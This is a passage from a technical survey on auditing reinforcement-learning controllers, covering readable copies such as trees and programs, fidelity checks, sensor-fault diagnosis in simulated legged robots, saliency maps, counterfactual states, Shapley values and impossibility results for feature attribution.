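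Across six control tasks, these trees matched or beat the alternatives, by up to 33% in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. This is good evidence that a readable controller can perform well. Readable controllers trained with older methods did perform badly. When Bastani and colleagues used an earlier algorithm to train a tree directly on cart-pole, it scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes.

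A controller can also be a short program. Early program-synthesis methods used a neural policy to guide the search and struggled even with cart-pole. More recent systems don't need an original policy because a language model writes the candidate programs. A simulator runs and scores each program, and the language model then proposes changes to the best ones, given their scores. Meaningful variable names and comments can make the programs easier to read, but the comments may not match what the code does. Like any optimiser, the search can also exploit the simulator's errors.

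### Choosing between them

If the controller is already in service and will stay there, the auditor has to make a readable copy of it, because a new readable controller, however good, is no evidence about the old one. A fault in the copy may not exist in the original, so it has to be checked there. For example, Bastani and colleagues found a state in a simplified Pong in which their decision tree could miss the ball, but the neural network it was copied from did not have that fault.

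When the engineers can still change what they deploy, it makes sense to try a readable controller first and use a neural network only if the readable one performs too much worse. They can also deploy the copy itself, which is what VIPER was for. The auditor should then test the copy like any other controller, because its performance matters and its match to the original no longer does.

In the table below, "queries" means asking the original for its action in states that the auditor chooses.

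| Form | Suitable actions and inputs | Size | Performance cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with constant leaves (VIPER) | Discrete actions; a few named inputs | 3 nodes for cart-pole, 769 for Pong, 9,757 for half-cheetah | None on the first two, 4% on half-cheetah | Queries, simulator, $Q$-values or action probabilities |
| Oblique rules with linear actions (ORCAID) | Continuous actions; numerical and yes/no inputs | 19 to 3,215 parameters over nine tasks | From none to 22% of the return | Queries, simulator |
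| Blended linear rules (fuzzy) | Continuous actions; a few named inputs | 4 to 16 rules for a lunar lander | Unknown; 2% to 19% of actions differ | Logs of states and actions |
| Linear scores (EXPLAIN) | Discrete actions; numerical inputs | One weight per input and action | Small on three fairly simple tasks | Logs that include $Q$-values |
| Symbolic expression (SINDy-RL) | Continuous actions; inputs with physical meaning | A few terms if the library suits the task | Depends on the library; unreliable outside the data | Logs or queries |
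| Recovered cost function | Controllers that are close to optimal for some cost | A few weights | Not a controller until someone optimises it | Logs and a good model of the plant |
| Differentiable control tree | Continuous actions; named inputs | 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks | None to speak of on six tasks | No original; simulator and reward |
| Sparse mixture of small experts (SMoSE) | Continuous actions; named inputs | A router and a few small controllers | Depends on the task and the number of experts | No original; simulator and reward |
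| Program from language-model-guided search | Discrete or continuous actions; named inputs | Usually a page of code or less | Depends on the task and the search budget | No original; simulator and a score |

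## Checking that the copy is faithful and that people can read it

A copy can match every recorded decision and still be wrong about how the controller works. In the temperature plant $x'=1.2x+u$ with the controller $u=-x$, the deviation $x$ and the action $u$ both shrink to a fifth of their previous values at each step if nothing disturbs the plant. A learner that has the previous action as an input can therefore fit the copy $u_t=0.2\,u_{t-1}$, which reproduces the recording exactly without using the temperature. If a draught then adds 0.01 to the deviation, the original controller shrinks this addition to 0.002 in one step, but under the copy it grows by 20% a step and passes 1 after 26 steps.

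Fidelity is how closely a copy matches the original, on a stated measure and a stated set of situations. This copy has perfect fidelity on undisturbed recordings but none in its response to a draught. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and each can catch errors that earlier ones miss.

### Agreement on recorded states

For discrete actions, the usual measure is the share of states in which both policies choose the same action. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write it as

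$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)\},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the copy, $\pi^*$ the original, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise. For continuous actions, researchers use the mean squared error or $R^2$, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the original's actions. A perfect copy has an $R^2$ of 1, and a copy that always outputs the average action has an $R^2$ of 0.

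Both measures can be high even when the copy misses important behavior. If a controller brakes in 1% of states, a copy that never brakes agrees with it in the other 99%, so the auditor should report agreement separately for each action. In a walking robot, most of the variation in the actions comes from the repeating leg cycle. Suppose the cycle accounts for 95% of the variance. A copy that reproduces the cycle perfectly and captures only half of the remaining variance has an $R^2$ of 0.975, although that remainder includes all the robot's reactions to trouble.

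At 50 decisions a second, consecutive states are almost identical, so a random split of the recording puts near-duplicates of the training states into the test set. Holding out whole episodes for testing avoids this.

Even an accurate agreement score is a poor guide to how well the copy performs. Qian and colleagues copied game-playing policies for two Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine possible actions, one copy agreed with its original in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, which has 18, another copy agreed in only 54.7% of states but outplayed its original. Several of the 18 actions probably do much the same thing at any given moment, so many of the mismatches may have been harmless. But an auditor who used the Road Runner copy to predict the original's next action would be wrong about 45% of the time.

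### Weighting each mistake by its cost

The auditor can give more importance to states where a mistake is expensive. With the weight $w(s)$ from VIPER, which is the most return that one wrong action can lose in state $s$, the weighted agreement is

$$F_w=\frac{\sum_{s} w(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)\}}{\sum_{s} w(s)}.$$

Suppose a lander can lose 2 points in each of nine states high above the ground and 100 points in one state just before touchdown. A copy that is wrong only at touchdown has a plain agreement of 90% and a weighted agreement of 15%. A copy that is right only at touchdown has a plain agreement of 10% and a weighted agreement of 85%, but an auditor can't rely on it to understand the approach. It therefore makes sense to report both numbers.

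Like VIPER's weights, weighted agreement gives too little weight to any state whose danger the original has underestimated. It also covers only the recorded states, so the copy $u_t=0.2\,u_{t-1}$ gets 100% whatever the weights are.

### Letting the copy run the plant

The next check is to run the copy as the controller and compare its return with the original's. This catches small errors that build up in the closed loop, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call drift. It would have distinguished the two double-pendulum copies in the previous section, even though their average action error could not.

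This check reveals more on some tasks than on others. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 copies of neural-network policies for *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. On simple control tasks such as cart-pole, the copies almost always matched the original's return. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell well short on average, even with the best training method.

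A copy can also get a higher reward than the original, which helps an engineer who wants to deploy it but is a problem for an auditor. On a simulated multi-lane ring road, Paleja and colleagues copied large neural networks into trees with 31 leaves. The trees' average reward was 1,249. The networks' average was 1,012, with a standard error of 141, so some of them probably drove badly. If the trees were copied from those same networks, the copying removed the failures that an audit would look for.

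The copy can also have the same average return as the original but fail in different episodes. Suppose each falls in 50 of 1,000 episodes. If the falls are unrelated, both will fall in only about two or three of the same episodes, and the auditor will learn little about the original's falls by studying the copy's. The auditor should run both from the same starting states with the same disturbances, and count how many of the original's failures the copy reproduces.

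How well the copy performs also depends on the conditions. Without disturbances, the copy $u_t=0.2\,u_{t-1}$ controls the temperature as well as the original does, provided it starts with the right previous action.

### Agreement under shifts and faults

The auditor can expose that copy with one test, which raises the temperature reading in a recorded state by 0.5, leaves the previous action alone, and gives the result to both policies. The original's action changes by 0.5 and the copy's doesn't change. The test takes almost no effort because it doesn't need a plant. The auditor should use faults that the sensors can really have, because arbitrary changes produce impossible inputs, such as a foot that is in the air and bearing weight.

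In a more demanding version of the test, the auditor runs the original controller on a changed plant, for example one with a weak motor or a slippery floor, and measures how well the copy agrees with it in the states the original reaches. The auditor can then let the copy control the same plant and see whether it fails in the same conditions as the original.

These tests cover only the faults someone thought to try. Testing faults in combination can also hide errors. If the auditor always makes two sensors fail together, a copy that relies on the wrong one will pass.

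### Using the copy to find a broken sensor

The most direct check is to use the copy for its intended job and see whether its answers are right. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, with a neural-network policy that makes several kinds of legged robot walk. They froze the policy and ran it on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot. The policy depends so heavily on its sensors that a constant error of 0.3 radians per second in the gyroscope's turn-rate reading prevented walking in all 16 test episodes.

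Their copy predicts the targets for the robot's 12 joints as a regular gait plus corrections:

$$u_{t,j}=g_j(\varphi_t,v)+\mathrm{clip}\left(r_{t,j}\right),\quad\text{where}\quad r_{t,j}=\sum_i c_{i,t,j}+b_j(\varphi_t,v).$$

Here $u_{t,j}$ is the target for joint $j$ at time step $t$, and $g_j$ is the gait, which depends only on the commanded speed $v$ and the phase $\varphi_t$, or how far the robot is through its stride. The correction $r_{t,j}$ is the sum of a baseline $b_j$ and a contribution $c_{i,t,j}$ from each of 57 inputs, and the clip keeps it between −0.15 and 0.15. Each contribution is the input's reading times a weight that varies smoothly over the stride. Because the baseline and contributions add up exactly to the correction before clipping, a reader can see how much of an odd correction came from each input. The copy is used only for diagnosis, and the frozen policy controls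 the robot throughout.

To find a faulty sensor, Ziegler and colleagues divided the stride into 20 parts and used healthy runs to record the normal correction for each joint and the normal contribution of each input. In a faulty run, they flag every joint and time step where the correction is more than two standard deviations from normal. The score of sensor $U$ is then

$$S_U=\sum_{(t,j)\ \text{flagged}}\;\sum_{i\in U}\left(c_{i,t,j}-\bar c_{i,j}\right)\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(r_{t,j}-\bar r_j\right),$$

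where the bars mark normal values for that part of the stride. Suppose a correction is 0.10 where 0.02 is normal. If the thigh sensor contributes 0.07 instead of its usual 0.01, its score rises by 0.06. If the gyroscope contributes −0.01 instead of 0, it was pulling the other way, and its score falls by 0.01. After adding this up over 16 faulty runs, the method names the sensor with the highest score out of 34 candidates.

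The repair then corrects that sensor's reading before it reaches the policy. If the sensor normally varies a lot over the stride, the repair replaces the reading with the sensor's healthy average for that phase of the stride. Otherwise it estimates a constant error and subtracts it, except for foot-contact readings, which it sets to fixed normal values. With an offset of 0.3 in the rear-left thigh sensor, the robot walked in 3 of 16 episodes before the repair. The copy attributed 49% of the abnormal correction to that sensor, and after the repair the robot walked in all 16 new episodes.

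This is a good test because repair intervenes on the original controller. Someone who misdiagnoses the fault replaces a healthy sensor and leaves the broken one in place, so the robot usually keeps failing.

For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues built a second copy from boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It used the same training data, gait and limit on corrections as the first copy. The two were almost equally accurate on healthy runs ($R^2$ of 0.9766 for the first and 0.9764 for the second), but the first identified 27 of 37 injected faults and the second identified 5.

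The table below gives the number of episodes in which the robot walked, meaning it stayed up for 20 seconds and kept close to the commanded velocity. The Go2 episodes cover 20 of the faults, with and without a sideways push. Go1 and ANYmal C are other four-legged robots.

| How the method chose the sensor to repair | Faults identified on Go2 (of 37) | Go2 walked (of 640) | Go1 walked (of 352) | ANYmal C walked (of 352) |
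|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 | 197 | 162 |
| Gait-plus-corrections copy | 27 | 429 | 305 | 265 |
| Boosted-tree copy | 5 | 277 | 266 | 239 |
| Gradients of the policy itself | 33 | 408 | 319 | 283 |
| Most unusual reading | 8 | 248 | – | – |
| Told the true faulty sensor | 37 | 451 | – | – |

On the Go2, repairing the sensor known to be faulty added 192 walking episodes compared with no repair. Using the first copy to choose the sensor added 170. Using the boosted trees added only 18, which was not a statistically significant gain (p = 0.076). Choosing the sensor with the most unusual reading did not help either, presumably because a stumbling robot produces unusual readings on all its sensors.

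The $R^2$ may be a poor measure of how well each copy reproduces the corrections on which the diagnosis depends, because it comes from healthy runs and both copies share the same gait model. The boosted trees probably did badly because they give a constant output outside their training data. Their contribution stops growing when a broken sensor sends an extreme reading, while the linear copy's contribution keeps growing with the error. The experiment did not isolate this effect, and the two copies also flagged different time steps as abnormal, which may account for part of the gap.

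The choice of faults favours the first copy. Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 of the 22 main faults after seeing how well their method did on them in preliminary tests. For the nine of these that they repaired, the number of episodes with walking rose from 92 to 219 out of 288, a gain of 44 percentage points. For the other eleven, it rose from 167 to 210 out of 352, a gain of 12 points. The 12-point gain is the better guide to how the method would do on new faults.

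The ranking also changed on the other robots, where new copies were fitted. On the Go2, the first copy led to more walking than the policy's own gradients did. On Go1 and ANYmal C together, the gradients led to more, with 602 of 704 episodes against 570 for the first copy. The boosted trees achieved 64% of the first copy's gain on Go1 and 75% on ANYmal C, compared with 11% on the Go2. The trees had a different design on the other two robots, so the comparison is less direct, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that boosted trees are always bad at diagnosis.

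A version that detects the fault while the robot is walking raised the Go2's total to 382 of 640. It raised no false alarms in 64 healthy episodes, so its false-alarm rate is probably below about 6%. But every fault was present from the first step, and nearly all the detections came at 5.5 seconds, the earliest the method allowed. Faults that appear midway through an episode could be harder to detect.

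All this evidence comes from one policy in simulation, but it establishes that an auditor cannot judge from a copy's accuracy on healthy runs whether it will be useful for diagnosis. An auditor who has the policy's weights should also try its gradients, since they identified at least as many faults as the copy did.

### Why equally accurate copies disagree

Copies disagree when the recording cannot tell two explanations apart. Give the temperature plant two thermometers that always show the same value, and let the original use only the first, so that $u=-x_1$. Any copy of the form

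$$u=-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2),\qquad w_1+w_2=1,$$

then fits the recording perfectly. If the first thermometer starts reading 0.5 too high, the original's action changes by −0.5. The copy with $w_1=1$ predicts this correctly, the copy with $w_1=0.5$ predicts −0.25, and the copy with $w_1=0$ predicts no change. A reader of the last copy would conclude that the first thermometer doesn't matter.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Controllers are especially prone to it because the closed loop makes their inputs correlated. In the opening example, the previous action predicted the temperature perfectly only because the controller kept working as usual, so more recordings of normal operation would not have helped. A related problem is that learned system models can predict performance accurately and still have the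 wrong gradients.

Decision trees add another source of disagreement. The training algorithm chooses the best first split and then builds the rest of the tree beneath it. When two inputs are almost equally good for that split, changing a few episodes in the data can change which one the algorithm chooses, and the rest of the tree changes with it.

An auditor can test for this by refitting the copy:

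1. Write down the conclusion to be tested in a form that can be compared, such as "the most important sensor in this fault is the gyroscope" or "the controller brakes above 4 metres per second".
2. Collect new episodes for each refit, or resample whole episodes from the old ones. Resampling single time steps would give every copy nearly the same data.
3. Train 20 or so copies with different random seeds.
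4. Discard any copy that is clearly less accurate than the best, using a margin set in advance.
5. Count how many of the remaining copies lead to the same conclusion.

If 12 of 20 copies put the gyroscope first and 8 put the thigh sensor first, the auditor cannot tell from them which one the original relies on, and should report that. Even if all 20 agree, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

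Agreement among the refits can be misleading, though. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, always divides the credit equally between two identical thermometers. All 20 copies would have $w_1=0.5$, which is wrong if the original uses only the first thermometer. So the auditor should include at least one different kind of model. Comparing Ziegler and colleagues' two copies would have revealed a problem, because the copies pointed to different sensors for many of the same faults.

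When the copies disagree, the auditor can settle the matter by querying the original. The disagreement shows which input to change. Here, a single query that changes only $x_1$ rules out every copy except the one with $w_1=1$.

### Can people use the copy?

A faithful copy doesn't help if nobody can work with it. Researchers have used several measures of whether people can work with a copy, but most are far from what an auditor needs.

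Paleja and colleagues ran an online survey with 34 people. Each participant saw three models of a driving controller: a control tree, the same kind of tree written out as paragraphs of rules, and a neural network. For each model, participants calculated the output by hand for three different sets of inputs. Every answer had two parts, acceleration and lane change, so the maximum score for each model was six.

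Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraphs than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraphs did not differ significantly. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, showing a picture of the traffic did not make the models easier to understand, and practice did not help people more with trees than with networks. People were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired later or because the first questions were easier.

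This is reasonable evidence that people can follow a small tree. But following one takes only a few comparisons and a little arithmetic, and a tree can easily be simpler to follow than a neural network. The participants did not predict what the car would do over the next ten seconds, or in which traffic it would crash. The trees were also the controllers themselves, so the survey did not test whether people can learn about one model by reading a copy of it.

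The SILVER study by Qian and colleagues did test a copy, with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. SILVER groups states by how much each input contributed to the action, finds states on the boundaries between groups, records the original controller's action in each, and fits a readable model to these examples. For Ms. Pac-Man, this gave only 36 labelled states. Each participant used the resulting decision tree to infer the action in four game states. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, then asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5.

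Qian and colleagues conclude that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent, but their study design doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The study scored participants against the tree's output, so someone could get every answer right and still be wrong about the original agent. The tree's inputs were 16 numbers from an image-processing network, with no known meaning. A typical question in the tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, which anyone can answer without knowing where the ghosts are. Trust is also an odd goal for an audit, because the most valuable result may be a good reason to distrust the controller.

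Kohler and colleagues tried to measure readability without people. They used the time a computer needs to calculate one action to represent the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as a Python program without loops or array operations. Before this rewriting, large and small models of the same type got almost the same scores.

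Trees are easier to read than neural networks when measured by time, but when measured by size, a network can be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This makes sense because a balanced tree with 128 leaves needs only seven comparisons for one action but contains 127 in total. Any claim that a controller is readable should therefore state the reader's task, such as tracing one logged failure or looking for an unknown failure regime.

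Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against the conclusions of earlier user studies and ran no new ones. The measures help spot a copy that is far too large to read, but they cannot show whether its contents mean anything to a reader. For example, renaming an input from `s[6]` to `left_leg_contact` makes the program easier to understand even though it makes it longer.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models compare ORCAID's oblique rules with ordinary trees and Cubist, an older rule learner. Each model answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5 and then gave a verdict, without seeing how well the copies performed. For Mountain Car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and the ordinary tree 2.1. In seven of the nine tasks, all six models chose ORCAID over the ordinary tree. In the other two, the models split evenly, and the tree had slightly higher average scores.

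Nobody has yet checked these verdicts against the judgments of human readers, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave that to future work. The six language models may also share biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent judges. A better test would give a language model the copy and a new state, ask it to predict what the original will do, and score the prediction.

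Readers can also easily rate a copy as clear and do its arithmetic correctly when the copy is wrong. None of these four evaluations measured whether readers can predict failure. Even a perfect copy may not be enough for that, because where a controller fails also depends on the plant it controls.

To test whether people can read the copy, an auditor could run the original in, say, 40 operating conditions and then ask readers to predict which ones made it fail. The original should fail in half of them, because if failures are rare, readers can score well by always answering "no failure". One group gets the copy and a description of the plant, and another gets only the description. The difference between their scores shows how much the copy helps. A third group should get a deliberately wrong copy of the same size. If they rate it as clear as the first group rates the real one, the auditor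 can ignore the clarity ratings.

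## Finding which inputs and which moments drive the behaviour

An auditor can also learn what a controller relies on without making a copy of it. The auditor can change an input and see how the controller's action changes, which gives an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to an action. The auditor can also change the action at some moment and see how the episode ends, which gives a score for each time step. Errors in a copy can't affect these scores, but people often draw conclusions that the scores don't support.

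### Gradients

The gradient is the derivative of the action with respect to each input. It measures only how much the action would change if an input's current value changed very slightly. An auditor with the weights can compute all the derivatives for one action in a single backward pass through the network. An auditor without the weights can approximate them well with two queries per input.

Suppose the output of the temperature controller from the earlier sections is limited to a magnitude of 1. It then applies $u=-x$ for deviations between −1 and 1, and $u=-1$ for anything warmer. At a deviation of 3, the gradient is zero, so a small sensor error would have no effect and the controller would keep cooling at full power. The temperature still affects the action, because the controller cools at full power only when the deviation is at least 1.

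Integrated gradients, a popular variant, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is −1 over the first third of the line and zero over the rest, so the attribution is $3\times(-1/3)=-1$, which accounts for the whole action. With a baseline of 2, the attribution is 0. The method measures how the input changed the action from its value at the baseline, so an attribution means little unless the auditor also reports the baseline.

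A gradient's units depend on the sensor, so raw gradients can't be compared directly across sensors. A gradient of 2 on a sensor that is never wrong by more than 0.01 can change the action by about 0.02. A gradient of 0.1 on a sensor that can be wrong by 5 can change it by about 0.5, if the response stays linear that far. The auditor should multiply each gradient by a realistic error for that sensor before ranking the inputs.

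### Blurring part of the picture

When a controller acts from images, the gradient of a single pixel is hard to interpret. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, note that changing an image along the gradient tends to produce pictures that don't look realistic. They blur a small region instead. For a frame $I$ and a location $(i,j)$, they compute

$$I'=I\odot(1-M_{ij})+A\odot M_{ij},\qquad S_{ij}=\tfrac12\,\bigl\lVert \ell(I)-\ell(I')\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

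Here $A$ is a blurred version of the whole frame, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is highest at $(i,j)$ and fades out over several pixels, so $I'$ is the original frame blurred around that point. The logits $\ell$ are the numbers the network converts into action probabilities, and $S_{ij}$ measures how much they change when the frame is blurred there. If the blur covers the ball, for example, the frame no longer shows exactly where the ball is. Plotting $S_{ij}$ over the frame gives a heat map called a saliency map. The frames were 80 by 80 pixels, and Greydanus and colleagues computed the score only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes about 256 runs of the network per frame instead of 6,400.

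They used logits because the maps looked sharper than with probabilities, but logits make the scores harder to interpret. If a smudge moves two logits from (5, 0) to (8, 3), the score is 9 even though the action probabilities stay the same. If it moves them from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0), the score is only 0.02, but the preferred action changes. An auditor should therefore compute the change in the probabilities as well. Smudging an empty area also changes nothing, so the map could not show that a car accelerates because the lane ahead is empty.

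The score also doesn't show which action a region favours. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) addresses this with an explainer network that produces a separate map for each available action.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents with a planted flaw. They added a few pixels encoding an expert agent's action to the top of each game frame. They trained some agents to predict the expert's action from these frames, and control agents to do the same from frames where the added pixels were random. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, the maps clearly showed that only the first group depended on the added pixels.

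They then showed videos of one agent from each group to 31 students. Without the maps, 15 students thought the flawed agent had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the control. After watching the same videos with the maps, 8 chose the flawed agent and 18 the control. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. The result is still decent evidence that a map can reveal a crude shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanies the right action in training but isn't the reason it is right. But the extra pixels were in a fixed place where nothing else happened, and most real shortcuts will be harder to spot.

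The maps also helped diagnose a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. They were bright along the corridors and dark on the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

### What happened when researchers tested the maps

Most users of saliency maps don't make that kind of check. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about reinforcement-learning agents that were based on saliency maps. All 46 relied on reading the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim, that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, would be hard to disprove with any experiment.

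Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in the form "these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour". They then test the claim with an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor with the rest held fixed. Blurring is also an intervention, but it changes the pixels and produces a frame that the game could never show. They use Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the positions of objects directly, so the altered frames are ones the game would draw.

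They tested three claims, with three types of saliency map for each. The first concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the maps are bright there, so people had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, shifting the bricks sideways should move the bright area along with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

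The second claim was about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to choose its route. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers, and ran 50 samples of each. The agent did worse by differing amounts, often because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were at most 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

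This result partly supports the maps. They were bright on the score, and the agent did depend on it, which is a serious weakness. But their brightness didn't show which changes to the score would do the most damage.

The third claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. For one of the five enemies, the recording seemed to support this, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy nearer and farther, the correlation was −0.028. Moving the other four also gave correlations close to zero. An auditor with only the recording might have wrongly reported that saliency depended on the first enemy's distance.

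In the tunnel and enemy experiments, the researchers measured how the maps changed, but not how the agent played. Their results show that the maps are not good evidence of the agent's behaviour, but the agent might still aim at some tunnels or avoid nearby enemies. The experiments also cover only two games and one training method. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't be trusted to explain it, which seems about right.

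### The nearest state with a different action

A counterfactual state is a state close to the real one in which the controller would act differently:

$$s'=\arg\min_{z}\;d(s,z)\quad\text{such that}\quad \pi(z)\neq\pi(s),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between states. If a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and the room is at 18.2, the counterfactual state is a room at 19. This gives the auditor a threshold and a direction, and one query is enough to check it. For continuous actions, almost any change of state changes the action slightly, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference counts.

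The choice of $d$ affects which counterfactual is nearest. If $d$ adds up metres and degrees, a drone's nearest counterfactual may be a change in height or in tilt, depending on how the auditor scaled them. With images, the nearest state in pixel terms is often the original frame plus invisible noise. Olson and colleagues (2019), cited by Atrey and colleagues, use a generative neural network to produce the altered states, which should help keep them realistic. Even a good counterfactual shows only one way to change the action. A lander at a certain height might fire its engine if it were a little lower or falling a little faster, but the auditor would see only the nearer of the two.

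### Shapley values and the two thermometers

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the members of a team. In an attribution, the inputs are the team and the action is the payout. With $N$ the set of all $n$ inputs, the value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The function $v(S)$ is the expected action when only the inputs in $S$ have their actual values. The formula's value for input $i$ is the change in the expected action when $i$ is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The values for all the inputs always add up to the difference between the actual action and the average action.

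The difficulty is deciding what to do with the inputs outside $S$. One option is to condition on the data, averaging over the recorded states in which the inputs in $S$ have these values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The other is to intervene, which sets the inputs in $S$ to their actual values and draws the rest from the data without regard to $S$:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr].$$

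The two thermometers from the previous section show how much this matters. The controller is $u=-x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Suppose the average reading is 0 and both thermometers now read 2.

| Inputs with their actual values | Expected action, conditioning | Expected action, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | −2 | −2 |
| $x_2$ only | −2 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

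The columns differ only in the third row. Conditioning on $x_2=2$ picks out states where $x_1$ is also 2, so the expected action is −2. Intervening on $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its average, so the expected action stays at 0. With two inputs there are two orders, and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12(-2-0)+\tfrac12\bigl(-2-(-2)\bigr)=-1,\qquad \phi_2^{\text{cond}}=-1,$$

$$\phi_1^{\text{int}}=\tfrac12(-2-0)+\tfrac12(-2-0)=-2,\qquad \phi_2^{\text{int}}=0.$$

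Conditioning splits the credit equally between the two readings, while intervening gives all of it to $x_1$. The auditor needs the interventional values to find out which thermometer would disturb the controller if it broke. Using the conditional values, the auditor might wrongly conclude that a fault in either thermometer matters and recommend protecting the one the controller ignores. The conditional values measure how informative each reading is about the action, so an engineer could use them to choose a sensor for monitoring the controller from outside.

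Conditional values have a more serious problem in an audit, because they depend only on what the controller does in states like those in the data. For example, the controller $u=9x_1-10x_2$ acts exactly like $u=-x_1$ when the thermometers agree, and its conditional values are again −1 and −1. But if the second thermometer reads 0.1 too high, the controller's action changes by −1. The interventional values are 18 and −20, which are large enough that an auditor should notice the problem.

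Intervening can test a controller on sensor readings that seem impossible, such as one thermometer at 2 and the other at 0. This is often an advantage, because a broken thermometer produces that kind of disagreement. The usual objection, that intervening tests impossible inputs, is stronger for camera images and joint angles. Many combinations of these really are impossible, and the network's outputs for them may not matter.

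Scoring correlated inputs as a group avoids having to choose between the two definitions. The pair of thermometers gets −2 under both, although the auditor then doesn't know which thermometer the controller uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that one group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary linear attributions fail on some very simple functions, but that attributions to groups can succeed.

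Computing exact Shapley values requires $v(S)$ for every subset of inputs. Two inputs have four subsets, but the 57 inputs in the legged-robot study by Ziegler and colleagues have about $1.4\times10^{17}$, so software such as SHAP samples the subsets.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular attribution methods can fail to answer the questions people most often ask of them. The main theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

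A controller with one input shows why completeness is a problem. Suppose three controllers each set a car's brake from its speed, and the baseline is a stationary car with the brake off.

| Controller | Brake at 10 m/s | Attribution to speed | Brake at 11 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.05 per m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Rises by 0.1 per m/s up to 8 m/s, then falls by 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
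| Rises by 0.1 per m/s up to 5 m/s, falls by 0.1 up to 10 m/s, then rises by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first two controllers have the same attribution, but one brakes harder when the car speeds up and the other brakes less. The third has an attribution of zero, although it responds to speed everywhere. Any complete method would give these attributions, because with one input the attribution has to equal the change in output from the baseline.

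The general theorem needs two further conditions. The input must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range that the auditor is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that do anything the auditor wants to distinguish near the current input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy this. Under these conditions, for any two behaviours near the current input, there are models that behave in these two ways and get the same attribution. Any test based on the attribution alone then satisfies

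$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss does equally well.

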